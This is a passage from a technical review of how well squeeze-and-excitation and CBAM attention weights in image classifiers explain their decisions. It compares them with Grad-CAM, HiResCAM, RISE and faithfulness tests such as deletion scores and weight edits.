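The shuffling result depends heavily on softmax and on recurrent networks. If an LSTM spreads information so widely that all its word vectors are close to the same vector $h$, then

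$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t \approx h \sum_t \alpha_t = h,$$

whatever the weights $\alpha_t$ are, because they sum to 1. Channel weights have no fixed sum, and channels are not interchangeable, since later layers read each one with its own parameters. Swapping the weights of channels A and B in the example would raise the margin from 1.09 to 4.63. Nobody should assume that shuffling channel weights is harmless because shuffling attention over words often was.

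Different weights can give the same output here too. In the example, weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 would give the same margin of 1.09 as the actual weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because the block might never compute those alternative weights for any image. The contributions of B and C would also differ, so the same margin would come from a different calculation.

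The objection does not apply to rescaling, because rescaling changes the parameters once, gives a network that works for all images, and leaves every contribution unchanged. Its weakness, as described above, is that ordinary training may not produce such networks.

The equal-weights check needs a small change for SE blocks, because giving all channels the same weight would also remove weight differences that only offset differences in the channels' scale. A better baseline fixes each channel's weight at its average across images. If the network then makes the same decisions, image-to-image variation in the weights cannot explain them.

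Retraining from different random starting points is harder to use with channel weights because channel 117 in one network need not correspond to channel 117 in another, whereas the words of a text are the same for every model. An auditor would have to match channels by what they respond to before comparing their weights.

How widely a network mixes information before the attention step matters for spatial maps. Serrano and Smith found that far fewer attention weights had to be removed to change a decision when a convolution had mixed each word only with its close neighbours than when a recurrent network had mixed the whole text. Each position in a late spatial map of a deep convolutional network draws on a large part of the image, so such a map may be closer to the recurrent case.

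### The faithfulness violation test

Softmax and sigmoid weights share another weakness, which is that they are never negative. A weight can't show whether an input supported the prediction or opposed it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, built a test for this. They take the part $x^*$ of the input $x$ with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign, remove it and record the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

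$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means that confidence fell, as it should if $x^*$ supported the answer. A case counts as a violation if the explanation weight and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For attention weights, this means that confidence rose when the most heavily weighted part was removed.

In a related check on one of the models that answered questions about photographs, Liu and colleagues removed the 10% of image regions that received the most attention. The model's confidence in "donut" rose by 0.12 when it was asked what a girl was eating, and its confidence in "bat" rose by 0.08 when it was asked to name the object in a player's hand. For other questions, confidence fell, as expected.

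The table gives the share of violations for restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about photographs (VQA 2.0). The gradient here is how much the model's output changes when the attention weight changes slightly.

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
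| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues stress the missing sign as the cause of the violations. In their results, however, the size of the gradient without its sign reduced violations at least as much as the sign did, so a second cause is probably that raw attention often picks a word or region that hardly matters. Any rise in confidence after removal counts as a violation, however small, and removing an input with no real effect would produce a rise about half the time by chance. The 0.40 for photographs therefore doesn't mean that the top region strongly opposed the answer in 40 per cent of cases. Removal can itself disturb a model, although Liu and colleagues averaged over three methods of removal to limit this.

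Common faithfulness tests did not detect the problem. On two of the models for photographs, raw attention had violations in about 40 per cent of cases but matched or beat attention times gradient on two standard measures. Those measures remove or keep many inputs at once, which can hide an error in the top-ranked input. An auditor who tests a spatial map only by covering regions in order of brightness could miss the same fault.

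These models used softmax attention, and none of the results come from SE blocks or CBAM. One model attended over the grid of a ResNet-101, which resembles a spatial map, but the question also influenced where it attended. The reasoning about signs still applies to channel weights, as channel C in the example shows.

The best method in the table is also already familiar. If an SE block leads straight into averaging and a linear classifier, the gradient of the margin with respect to a channel weight is $w_c u_c$, and multiplying it by the weight gives

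$$s_c\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_c} = w_c s_c u_c,$$

where $m$ again stands for the margin. This is the channel's contribution. It has a sign, and rescaling the channel does not change it, because the gradient grows by the same factor by which the weight shrinks. In earlier blocks the product is only an approximation to the effect of removing a channel, but it still has both properties.

### Where the dispute stands

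Recent authors still disagree about how useful raw attention is. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that in models that combine images and text, attention shows how the model aligns its inputs, not what caused its answer. Kadem and Zheng view attention more favourably, as a partial but valuable signal that can suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the model.

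*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) found that attention in vision transformers can compete with purpose-built methods after some processing. A transformer layer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads. The paper's method, RFEM, combines each head's weights across layers and keeps only the values well above that head's average. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention by the gradient of a class score.

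Ayyar and colleagues removed image patches from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and scored each method by the difference the order made. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, RFEM scored 8.05, RFEM-Class 8.33, and AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, 8.69. These gaps are small compared with the variation between images, as each method's scores had a standard deviation of more than 1. RFEM-Class came first on two smaller datasets. RFEM was also faster than AttnLRP, taking 0.012 seconds per image compared with 0.09.

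This is good evidence that attention in vision transformers contains information about which regions matter. It doesn't show that the raw weights are reliable, because RFEM discards most of them and RFEM-Class adds the gradient, which also reduced violations for Liu and colleagues. RFEM without gradients also gives the same map whichever class the auditor asks about, so it can't separate evidence for the predicted class from evidence for a competing one.

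## How do the weights compare with Grad-CAM and other explanation methods?

SE blocks and Grad-CAM both assign a single weight to each channel. An SE block computes its weights during the forward pass, before the network has produced any class scores, whereas Grad-CAM computes its weights from the gradients of a chosen class's score. The two methods can therefore rank the same channels very differently. Only a few studies have compared explanations based on attention weights with Grad-CAM maps.

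### Grad-CAM's channel coefficients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed the method as a way to explain existing convolutional networks without altering or retraining them. An auditor picks a class $y$ with score $S_y$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last. If $A_c(i,j)$ is the response of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$, the coefficient of the channel is the average gradient of the score over all positions:

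$$\alpha_c^{y} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_y}{\partial A_c(i,j)}.$$

A positive coefficient means that a slightly stronger response across the channel would raise the score, and a negative one means that it would lower it. The heat map adds up the channels, each multiplied by its coefficient, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^{y}(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c^{y} A_c(i,j)\Big).$$

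Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because positions with negative totals probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less well. A Grad-CAM map is as coarse as the layer's grid, so software enlarges it before laying it over the image.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat when the auditor chooses the class "tiger cat" and the dog when the auditor chooses "boxer". An SE block produces one list of channel weights for the photograph, whichever class the auditor chooses.

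The three-channel example from earlier shows the same contrast. Selvaraju and colleagues allow any differentiable quantity in place of the class score, so an auditor can apply Grad-CAM to the margin. If the network ends in averaging and a linear classifier, the Grad-CAM coefficients are the readout parameters, up to a constant factor. Channels A, B and C get 0.2, 1.5 and −0.5. Swapping the winner and the competitor reverses the signs of these coefficients, but the channel weights stay at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8.

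Grad-CAM still takes the channel weight into account if the auditor applies it to the output of the SE block, because the responses there are $s_c u_c$. Before the ReLU, the map's value at each position is

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_c w_c\, s_c\, u_c(i,j),$$

which is that position's contribution to the margin.

Grad-CAM can produce noticeably different maps depending on whether an auditor applies it at the input or the output of the same SE block. In the example, the map's values before the ReLU add up to the margin of 1.09 at the block's output. At the input, they add up to −0.18 if the block has no bias terms, because the gradient also runs through the channel weights, as it did with Gradient × Input.

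### HiResCAM and the averaging step

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified a flaw in how Grad-CAM averages gradients. It gives every position in a channel the same coefficient, even if the score depends on the channel at some positions and not at others. Suppose a channel has responses of 4 and 1 at two positions, and the gradients there are 0 and 2. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM assigns the positions values of 4 and 1, giving the higher value to the position that has no effect on the score.

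HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies each response by its own gradient:

$$H^{y}(i,j) = \sum_c \frac{\partial S_y}{\partial A_c(i,j)}\,A_c(i,j).$$

HiResCAM gives the positions in the example 0 and 2. Draelos and Carin prove that the method is exact for the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one linear layer. The score of such a network is a sum of responses, each multiplied by a learned parameter, plus a constant. Each parameter is also the gradient of the score with respect to its response, so the products in HiResCAM are the terms in that sum.

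In tests on ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM often produced bigger and rounder highlights than HiResCAM. In one case, the Grad-CAM map suggested that a network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the image had also raised the score. An auditor looking for spurious features would want to see those other parts.

The flaw does not affect the last convolutional layer if the network averages over positions between that layer and the classifier. The gradient is then the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing, and Draelos and Carin show that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps at that layer. ResNet-50 has this design, with or without SE blocks, so the correction matters mainly for its earlier layers and for networks that end differently.

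It also matters for CBAM if an auditor applies Grad-CAM to the input of the module. Suppose the module multiplies position $(i,j)$ by $p_{ij}$ just before the final averaging. With the multipliers treated as constants, the gradient of the margin with respect to channel $c$ at that position is

$$\frac{1}{HW}\,w_c\, s_c\, p_{ij}.$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, which replaces every spatial weight $p_{ij}$ with the mean of the spatial map. Its heat map would look as if the module had treated all positions alike. HiResCAM keeps each $p_{ij}$ at its own position, and so does Grad-CAM when applied to the module's output.

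### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) uses no gradients or internal values. It covers random parts of the image many times and records the network's confidence in the chosen class each time. In the form that Jia and colleagues give, with $N$ random masks $M_n$ and confidence $f_y$, the map is

$$\mathrm{RISE}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_y(x \odot M_n)\,M_n.$$

A pixel gets a high value if the network tended to be confident when that pixel was visible. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks, each enlarged from a random grid of 8 by 8 cells, so one map required 4,000 runs of the network. Grad-CAM needs one run and a partial backward pass.

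| | Depends on the chosen class | Reflects the layers after the module | Extra cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE channel weights | No | No | None |
| CBAM's spatial map | No | No | None |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | Yes | Yes | Part of a backward pass |
| RISE | Yes | Yes | Thousands of runs |

RISE does not need access to the network's internals, but it can explain only what the network does with partly covered images, which may differ from what it does with whole ones.

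### Deletion and insertion scores

To compare such maps, researchers often use deletion and insertion scores, which put the covering and uncovering tests described earlier into a single number each. Let $P_{-f}$ be the network's confidence in its original answer after the removal of the fraction $f$ of pixels that the map ranks highest, and $P_{+f}$ its confidence when it receives only those pixels. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

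$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P_{-f}\,df, \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \int_0^1 P_{+f}\,df.$$

A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as signs of faithfulness. If confidence stayed at 1 until a tenth of the pixels were removed and then dropped to 0, the deletion score would be 0.10. If it fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, the score would be 0.50.

The scores also depend on the network. If a network's confidence drops sharply whenever a few pixels are missing, any map will get a low deletion score, even a useless one. A score therefore means little without comparing it to the same network's score when pixels are removed in random order.

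These scores measure something different from people's opinions of a map. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such mathematical metrics from subjective and objective user-based measures, and compares all three in a study with 166 participants. The paper describes how best to evaluate saliency maps as a question that is still open.

### Randomisation checks

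Another test replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers instead of altering the image. An explanation that describes what the network has learned should then change. According to Draelos and Carin's summary, a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues ran this test and another on networks trained with random labels. Grad-CAM and plain maps of the gradient at each pixel passed. Guided Backpropagation, which alters how gradients pass through each ReLU to get sharper pictures, still produced convincing maps. So did Gradient × Input and Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed to add fine detail by combining Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. An auditor who judged these maps by eye could have mistaken the outline of an object for evidence of learning.

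Replacing the parameters of every layer after an SE block with random numbers makes the class scores meaningless but leaves the block's channel weights unchanged, because the network computes those weights from the block's input. The same holds for CBAM's spatial map. Randomizing the parameters in the block itself or in earlier layers would change both the channel weights and the spatial map.

Training the attention block together with the later layers does not tie a given weight to a given class score, because the score also depends on parameters that aren't used to compute the weight. Joint training may well make the weights reflect what is useful to the later layers, but only on average over the training data. Passing the check wouldn't show that a map is accurate either, since a map can change when parameters are randomized and still be wrong about which regions mattered.

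### The pictures in the CBAM paper

The best-known visual evidence for CBAM comes from Grad-CAM. Woo and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional outputs of a ResNet-50 without attention, one with SE blocks and one with CBAM. The CBAM network's maps covered the labelled objects better, and its scores for the correct classes were higher. They inferred that the module helps the network make good use of its features. The Grad-CAM maps are consistent with this claim, which concerns how training with CBAM affects a network, not the module's own spatial maps.

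*Convolutional Block Attention* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018), the conference version of the paper, also includes a user study. Woo and colleagues randomly chose 50 ImageNet photographs that both the plain ResNet-50 and the CBAM version had classified correctly. For each photograph, 25 people saw the image, its label and two cut-out regions, one from each network, and judged which region seemed more "class-discriminative". Each region contained all positions with a Grad-CAM value of at least 0.6.

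| Answer | Votes | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CBAM network better | 667 | 53.4 |
| Plain network better | 288 | 23.0 |
| About equal | 295 | 23.6 |

People who had a preference chose the CBAM network in about 70 per cent of cases. Woo and colleagues present this as improved interpretability, but participants judged whether a region looked right for the label, so the study measured plausibility. They would favour a region that neatly covers a dog even if the network had also relied on the sofa. The flaw in Grad-CAM's averaging step does not cause this problem, because ResNet-50 averages over positions before its classifier.

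The test also used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, which limits the result further. An auditor usually cares most about mistakes, and a map that covers the labelled object may be the wrong explanation for a mistake.

### A heat map made from SE weights

Roxo, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *How to Squeeze An Explanation Out of Your Model*, tested whether SE weights could be used directly to make heat maps. They added a single SE block just before a network's final averaging step and trained the network with it. For each image, they selected the channels whose weights fell in the top 10 per cent of a normal distribution fitted to the observed weights. They combined the responses of those channels, enlarged the result and laid it over the image. Making the heat maps requires no gradients, so the method also works on unusual architectures, including networks that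 use video and sound to detect who is speaking.

The extra block hardly affected accuracy. ResNet-50 fell from 96.25 to 95.84 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and rose from 80.73 to 81.31 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Roxo and colleagues then compared the heat maps for ResNet-50 with those of Grad-CAM and three of its variants.

| Heat map | Deletion: CIFAR-10 | Deletion: CIFAR-100 | Insertion: CIFAR-10 | Insertion: CIFAR-100 |
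|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE weights, top 10% of channels | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| EigenGradCAM | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| FullGradCAM | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Roxo and colleagues call their method competitive, which is a fair description of the scores. The SE map came last on three of the four measures, by small amounts, and beat Grad-CAM on deletion for CIFAR-100. But the comparison doesn't include a random order of pixels or an estimate of how much the scores vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell whether any of these differences matter.

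It is also hard to tell how much the SE weights contributed to the score, because they only select the channels, and the map is drawn from those channels' responses. Roxo and colleagues enlarged the photographs to 128 by 128 pixels, which a standard ResNet-50 reduces to a final grid of 4 by 4. With only 16 cells and one object, usually near the centre, many different selections of channels might produce similar maps. Drawing the map from a random 10 per cent of channels, or from the channels with the strongest responses, would have tested this.

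The choice of method looks odd given the block's position. The block's output goes straight into averaging and, in ResNet-50, a linear classifier, so each channel's contribution is exactly $w_c s_c u_c$. An auditor who also read the classifier's parameters could map these contributions, still without a gradient. In the three-channel example, selecting by weight alone would pick channel A and leave out channel B, which decides the outcome.

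The SE map also stays the same whichever class the auditor asks about. This limitation is hard to see in photographs of single objects. It may be serious, because the weights in the last SE block of an earlier ResNet-50 barely differed between classes. Roxo and colleagues plotted the overall distribution of their weights but did not compare classes.

They did find that the maps depend on the task when they trained separate copies of ResNet-18 to recognise individual attributes in photographs of faces. Maps for hats, fringes and baldness concentrated on the top of the face, and maps for beards and double chins on the bottom. FullGradCAM marked similar regions, with less emphasis on the background. This suggests that the selected channels can hold useful information about location when a network has only one attribute to recognise. But the differences came from training a new network for each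 attribute, which is not an option for an auditor who wants to know why one network preferred one class to another.

### Keeping only the heavily weighted channels

Roxo and colleagues also measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the networks kept only their highest-weighted channels, from the top 95 per cent down to the top 5 per cent. Accuracy fell in all four networks as they kept fewer channels, and it fell more steeply at 25 per cent or below. The heat maps call for caution because they use only the top 10 per cent of channels, which evidently leaves out some that the networks needed.

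The experiment comes close to directly testing whether channel weights track importance, but it lacks a comparison with randomly chosen or lowest-weighted channels. Networks often have many partly redundant channels, so keeping a random half might also reduce accuracy only slightly. If accuracy fell much faster with random or lowest-weighted channels, that would be good evidence that the weights track importance. A similar rate of decline would mean that the weights added nothing to the selection.

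Keeping only a quarter of the channels degraded ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 less than ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. Roxo and colleagues attribute this to the first two models having more parameters. A simpler reason may be that more channels remained, since a quarter of the final channels is 512 in a standard ResNet-50 and only 128 in a ResNet-18.

### Wafer maps and CBAM

The wafer study by Jia and colleagues, described earlier, contains the most thorough test of Grad-CAM on a network with CBAM. They trained a ResNet-18 with a CBAM module after each of its four stages to sort wafer maps into nine classes, and applied Grad-CAM to the output of the last module. The classifier's accuracy averaged 90.1 per cent across the classes.

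The Grad-CAM heat maps did not track the defects. When Jia and colleagues removed the wafer from the picture's background, almost the same blob appeared in the upper left corner for every class. The correlation between map brightness and defect location averaged 0.037. Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.495 over three training runs. In the one run where they also removed pixels at random, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 and the random order scored 0.498.

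RISE scored 0.091 on that run, so a small share of the pixels did matter, and Grad-CAM missed them. The network's evidence was not spread too thinly for a map to find.

CBAM is probably not the cause, because DenseNet121, which has no attention modules, had the same problem. It scored 0.544 with Grad-CAM and 0.508 with a random order. The size of the final grid is a more likely cause. A standard ResNet-18 reduces a wafer map of 64 by 64 pixels to 2 by 2 cells, and each cell draws on the whole image. If the network kept this design, the Grad-CAM map had only four values, and enlarging it would produce the kind of blob in one corner that Jia and colleagues saw.

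HiResCAM would not have helped in that case. With averaging before the classifier, the map would already show how much each of the four cells contributed to the score. The error comes from assigning a cell's contribution to the pixels beneath it. Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to enlarge the map to the size of the image because convolutional networks usually preserve the image's layout, but for the wafer maps, the layout at the last layer may be too coarse to be useful.

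The blob also scored well on stability, a third measure in the study. Jia and colleagues rotated and shifted the wafers slightly, added noise, and compared the heat maps before and after. The similarity averaged 0.834, where 1 means no change. A map that doesn't depend on its input will always be stable, so an auditor should not treat stability as evidence of faithfulness.

The paper also shows the four CBAM modules' own spatial maps for one wafer with a central defect. The maps from the second and third modules have coarse patterns about the size of a quadrant. Jia and colleagues do not score the maps in the main text or the supplement. One wafer is not enough to judge them, and a coarse map can still correctly show what the network used.

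### How the test changes the ranking

The ranking of the networks also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. The background of a wafer map has the value zero, so filling a spot with zeros erases the evidence there. Blurring mixes each spot with its neighbours and may leave part of a compact defect visible. Jia and colleagues tested both replacements on one training run of each network. For the vision transformer ViT-Tiny, they used Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the network's layers.

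| Network and map | Deletion, zero fill | Deletion, blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The two transformers came first with zeros and last with blur. The CBAM network's score also got worse with blur, but by less than the others, so the change in ranking doesn't show that Grad-CAM became faithful on that network. Without a random order for the blurred version, there is no way to know whether 0.559 is better than chance.

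Jia and colleagues did not repeat their test of RISE using blur. The result would be worth knowing because RISE multiplies the covered pixels by zero when it builds its map. A deletion test that also fills with zeros favors RISE, since both measure how the network's output changes when pixels are set to zero.

RISE no longer led on a second dataset, MVTec AD, even with zeros. The networks had to tell good items from defective ones in photographs of objects and materials such as transistors, carpet and leather. For this dataset, the ResNet-18 with CBAM started from parameters trained on ImageNet. The table compares the two methods on this architecture, with one training run for each dataset.

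| Images | Map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer maps | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.531 |
| Wafer maps | RISE | 0.091 | 0.858 |
| MVTec AD | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 |
| MVTec AD | RISE | 0.886 | 0.905 |

On MVTec AD, Grad-CAM was far better on deletion and RISE somewhat better on insertion. RISE also overlapped slightly more with the marked defects, scoring 0.165 to Grad-CAM's 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller sample of images, a finer grid of masks hardly improved RISE's deletion score, which went from 0.893 with 16 by 16 cells to 0.839 with 32 by 32.

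Jia and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks represent images differently from those trained only on wafers. The task may also have contributed, because a blank patch on a photograph of leather can look like damage, so covering the real defect might leave the network just as confident that the item is defective. This could explain the high deletion score for RISE, but not why Grad-CAM didn't have the same problem. Two auditors who each tested a different one of these datasets would have drawn opposite conclusions about which method to trust for the same architecture.

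### Testing the attention weights themselves

Neither Woo and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues measured how faithful CBAM's own spatial maps are, and Roxo and colleagues tested channels selected by weight only as part of a heat map. The Decision Alignment Score doesn't fill this gap, because it combines the multipliers with the gradient and produces a single number for the whole module.

The missing test of CBAM would not be difficult. An auditor could enlarge each module's spatial map to the size of the image and compute its deletion and insertion scores, using both zeros and blur for the missing pixels. The auditor could then compare these scores with those of Grad-CAM, RISE and a random pixel order on the same network. The Grad-CAM map should be computed from the module's output so that it includes the effect of the spatial map.

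For an SE block, the auditor could remove channels in order of weight and record how quickly the margin falls, then repeat the test with channels in random order and ranked by contribution. In a late block, removing channels by contribution should lower the margin fastest almost by definition, so the test is useful mainly for showing how much more slowly the margin falls when channels are removed by weight, and whether it still falls faster than in random order.

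Both tests also need the baseline described earlier, which fixes the weights at their averages over many images. If a spatial map scored no better than the average map, it would only be marking where defects usually appear, such as near the edge of a wafer. The average map might get a good deletion score on typical wafers, but it would not help with a wafer whose defect is somewhere else.

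## What happens when the weights are edited or trained?

An auditor who edits a channel weight and checks whether the network's answer changes gets better evidence about cause than one who only reads the weight. Researchers have edited attention in several ways since 2017, and have also trained it to match regions that people marked. Most of them worked with spatial maps or Grad-CAM maps, so their results apply only indirectly to SE channel weights.

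### The signal that bypasses the block

In an SE-ResNet, the value of one channel after a residual block, leaving out the final ReLU, is

$$y = x + s\,u,$$

where $x$ is the block's input, which arrives by the shortcut, and $s\,u$ is the addition scaled by the channel weight. Setting $s$ to zero always removes $s\,u$ at that point and always leaves $x$. If $x$ is 3, $u$ is 2 and $s$ is 0.5, the edit lowers the channel from 4 to 3.

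The remaining 3 may contain the very pattern that the auditor wanted to remove, because the earlier blocks of the same stage add to the same channel. Ignoring the ReLUs again, the channel after $L$ blocks is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} s_l\,u_l.$$

Stage 4 of ResNet-50 has six blocks, so zeroing one weight there removes one of six additions. If the edited block comes early in the stage, the later blocks also compute their responses and weights from a changed input. Those blocks may restore part of what the edit removed, or they may make the change larger.

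Whether a channel can bypass its attention weight depends on where the module sits. Jia and colleagues placed CBAM after each stage of their ResNet-18, where it multiplies the whole sum, shortcut included, so a channel weight of zero would set the whole channel to zero. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, extended the SE block and kept the shortcut around it so that the network could adjust how much attention it applied. With that shortcut, the weights an auditor reads do not control everything that reaches the next layer.

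Other channels can also carry the same information. Suppose two channels both respond to grass and each contributes 1.5 to a margin, while everything else contributes −1.0, so the margin is 2.0. Removing either grass channel leaves a margin of 0.5 and the same class still wins, but removing both leaves −1.0 and the decision changes. An auditor who tested the channels one at a time could conclude that grass did not matter.

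### Three edits and what they test

The auditor can replace a channel's weight with its average over many images, with zero, or with the weight the block computed for another image. In the earlier three-channel example, channel B had a weight of 0.3, compared with an average of 0.10. The table adds a second image in which B's weight is 0.25.

| Edit to channel B | New weight | Margin | What the edit tests |
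|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.09 | |
| Fix at the average | 0.10 | −0.11 | Whether the decision needed this image's unusual weight |
| Set to zero | 0 | −0.71 | Whether the decision needed the channel's scaled signal |
| Take from the second image | 0.25 | 0.79 | Whether the other image's weight would have given the same decision |

Fixing a weight at its average, the baseline suggested earlier, keeps the channel working, so a decision that stays the same may still have needed the channel. In the example, the edit changes the decision, so the unusual weight mattered.

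Setting the weight to zero is a harsher test because a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, so later layers never received such a signal in training. If a channel normally adds about 1.2 on every image, later layers will have adjusted to that amount, and removing it may disturb decisions unrelated to the channel's pattern. The auditor should therefore make the same edit on other images and check whether the effect is specific to the decision in question.

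Replacing an image's attention weights with those from a second image avoids extreme values, because the block produced the new weights for an actual image. The swap can involve one channel or all of a block's attention weights. The choice of the second image matters, since weights may differ because of lighting or background. To test whether the weights carry information about the class, an auditor can compare swaps between images of different classes with swaps within one class. If the margin falls equally in both cases, the difference in class had little effect. The swapped weights still don't match the first image's responses, so even this test puts the network in a state it would not reach on its own.

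All three edits, when made in an early layer, also change the weights that later SE blocks compute. Freezing those later weights, as in the test with the covered hospital label, isolates the edit's direct effect.

### Replacing the weights with constants

In *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism* (2023), Huang, Zhong and colleagues ran images through trained networks with SE blocks and found that each channel's weight was nearly the same for every image. On a plot with one row per image, the weights form vertical stripes. When a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, most of the weights had settled by epoch 30.

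They then trained networks whose attention could not depend on the image at all. A learned list of numbers $\psi$ takes the place of the channel averages, so the weights are

$$v = \sigma(\mathcal{F}(\psi)),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the part of the attention module before the sigmoid. After training, $v$ is constant, and software can merge it into the preceding layer and delete the module.

These constants kept most of the benefit of SE blocks. The table gives the average precision, a measure of object-detection accuracy, for a detector built on ResNet-101 and tested on COCO photographs.

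| Attention | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0 |
| SE blocks | 40.5 |
| Learned constants | 40.2 |
| Both | 40.9 |

SE blocks added 1.5 points and constant weights added 1.2, so about four fifths of the improvement did not require weights that respond to the image. On ImageNet, constant weights raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13 to 76.70 per cent.

This is a serious problem for explaining single decisions with channel weights. It also fits poorly with the class differences that Hu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues plotted in the later blocks of ResNet-50. Both findings can be true if most channels hardly vary and a minority vary with the class. For detection, Huang and colleagues plotted only the first attention module, and early modules showed little difference between classes in the other studies too.

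The constants were present throughout training, so the other layers could adapt to them. Freezing the channel weights of a trained SE network at their averages might therefore do more damage. Huang and colleagues also report that their observation does not hold for spatial attention, which produces a different map for each image. Fixing CBAM's spatial map at its average would probably change more decisions than fixing its channel weights, but they did not test this.

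### Pruning by attention weight

Some pruning methods use attention weights to choose which channels to delete. If a low weight means that a channel is unimportant, deleting that channel should do little harm. *UCP* (2020) uses the SE block's sigmoid output directly as its measure of channel importance. *Channel Pruning Guided by Spatial and Channel Attention for DNNs* (2020) argues that these values do not fully reflect importance, but it was promoting a different attention module for the same purpose.

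An earlier method, *PCAS* (2018), inserts attention modules into an already trained network, trains the modules, and prunes channels using statistics of the attention weights over the training data. It reports smaller accuracy losses and greater compression than conventional methods on several architectures, including VGG, ResNet and MobileNet. This suggests that the weights contain some information about which channels can be removed. However, these modules were added for pruning, and the weights of an SE block that was part of the network from the start may behave differently.

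Good accuracy after pruning is weak evidence about what a particular decision relied on, because engineers usually retrain a pruned network, which lets the remaining channels compensate for the deleted ones. To find out what the original network relied on, an auditor would have to skip the retraining and compare the result with keeping randomly chosen channels. Roxo and colleagues did not include this control when they kept only the top-weighted SE channels.

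Averages can also hide channels that matter to only a few images. *PCAS* found that some channels had weak attention for all classes and others only for particular classes. Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for 99 others. Its average is 0.108, so a pruning rule might delete it with almost no effect on overall accuracy, even if the one class depended on it. An auditor would want to find a channel that detects a rare hospital label, but that channel could have a low average weight for the same reason.

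### Masking what a steering network attended to

The earliest of these tests of attended regions appears in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Kim and Canny (2017) trained networks on about 16 hours of recorded driving to predict steering from front-facing camera video. A convolutional network turned each frame into a 10-by-20 grid of positions, and softmax attention weighted the positions before an LSTM predicted the curve of the car's path.

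Kim and Canny grouped the highlighted positions into blobs, blacked out the pixels under one blob at a time, and measured how much worse the prediction became. They discarded 62 per cent of the blobs in one set of recordings and 58 per cent in another because masking them had no significant effect. They call these blobs "spurious", meaning that the network attended to a region that did not influence the steering. The term usually describes a feature that influences the output but should not.

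They explain the surplus by attention's role in such a network, which is to pick out everything that might be relevant and pass it to later layers for the final decision. For example, it attends to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, and the later layers then ignore them. An SE block or CBAM also acts before the final decision, so it too could give high weights to features that later layers ignore.

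The percentages are less exact than they look because the description of the method gives no threshold for a significant effect, and masking one blob at a time can miss regions that supply the same information. For example, if the lane markings on both sides of the road are redundant, covering only one side may have little effect.

The experiment also tested the effect of removing image regions, not of editing attention weights. The paper's introduction describes setting attention weights to zero, but its method section describes setting pixels to zero. Blacking out pixels changes the features that the network computes and the resulting attention map, while zeroing a weight would leave the features intact. The result is good evidence that bright regions of a softmax attention map often do not matter, but it doesn't show what would happen if an auditor edited the map.

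### Maps edited by hand

In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) edited the attention map of an attention branch network (ABN). A side branch of this network produces a single 14 by 14 map, which the main branch uses to weight the features. The map resembles CBAM's spatial map, but the side branch also learns to classify the image, which ties its map more closely to the classes.

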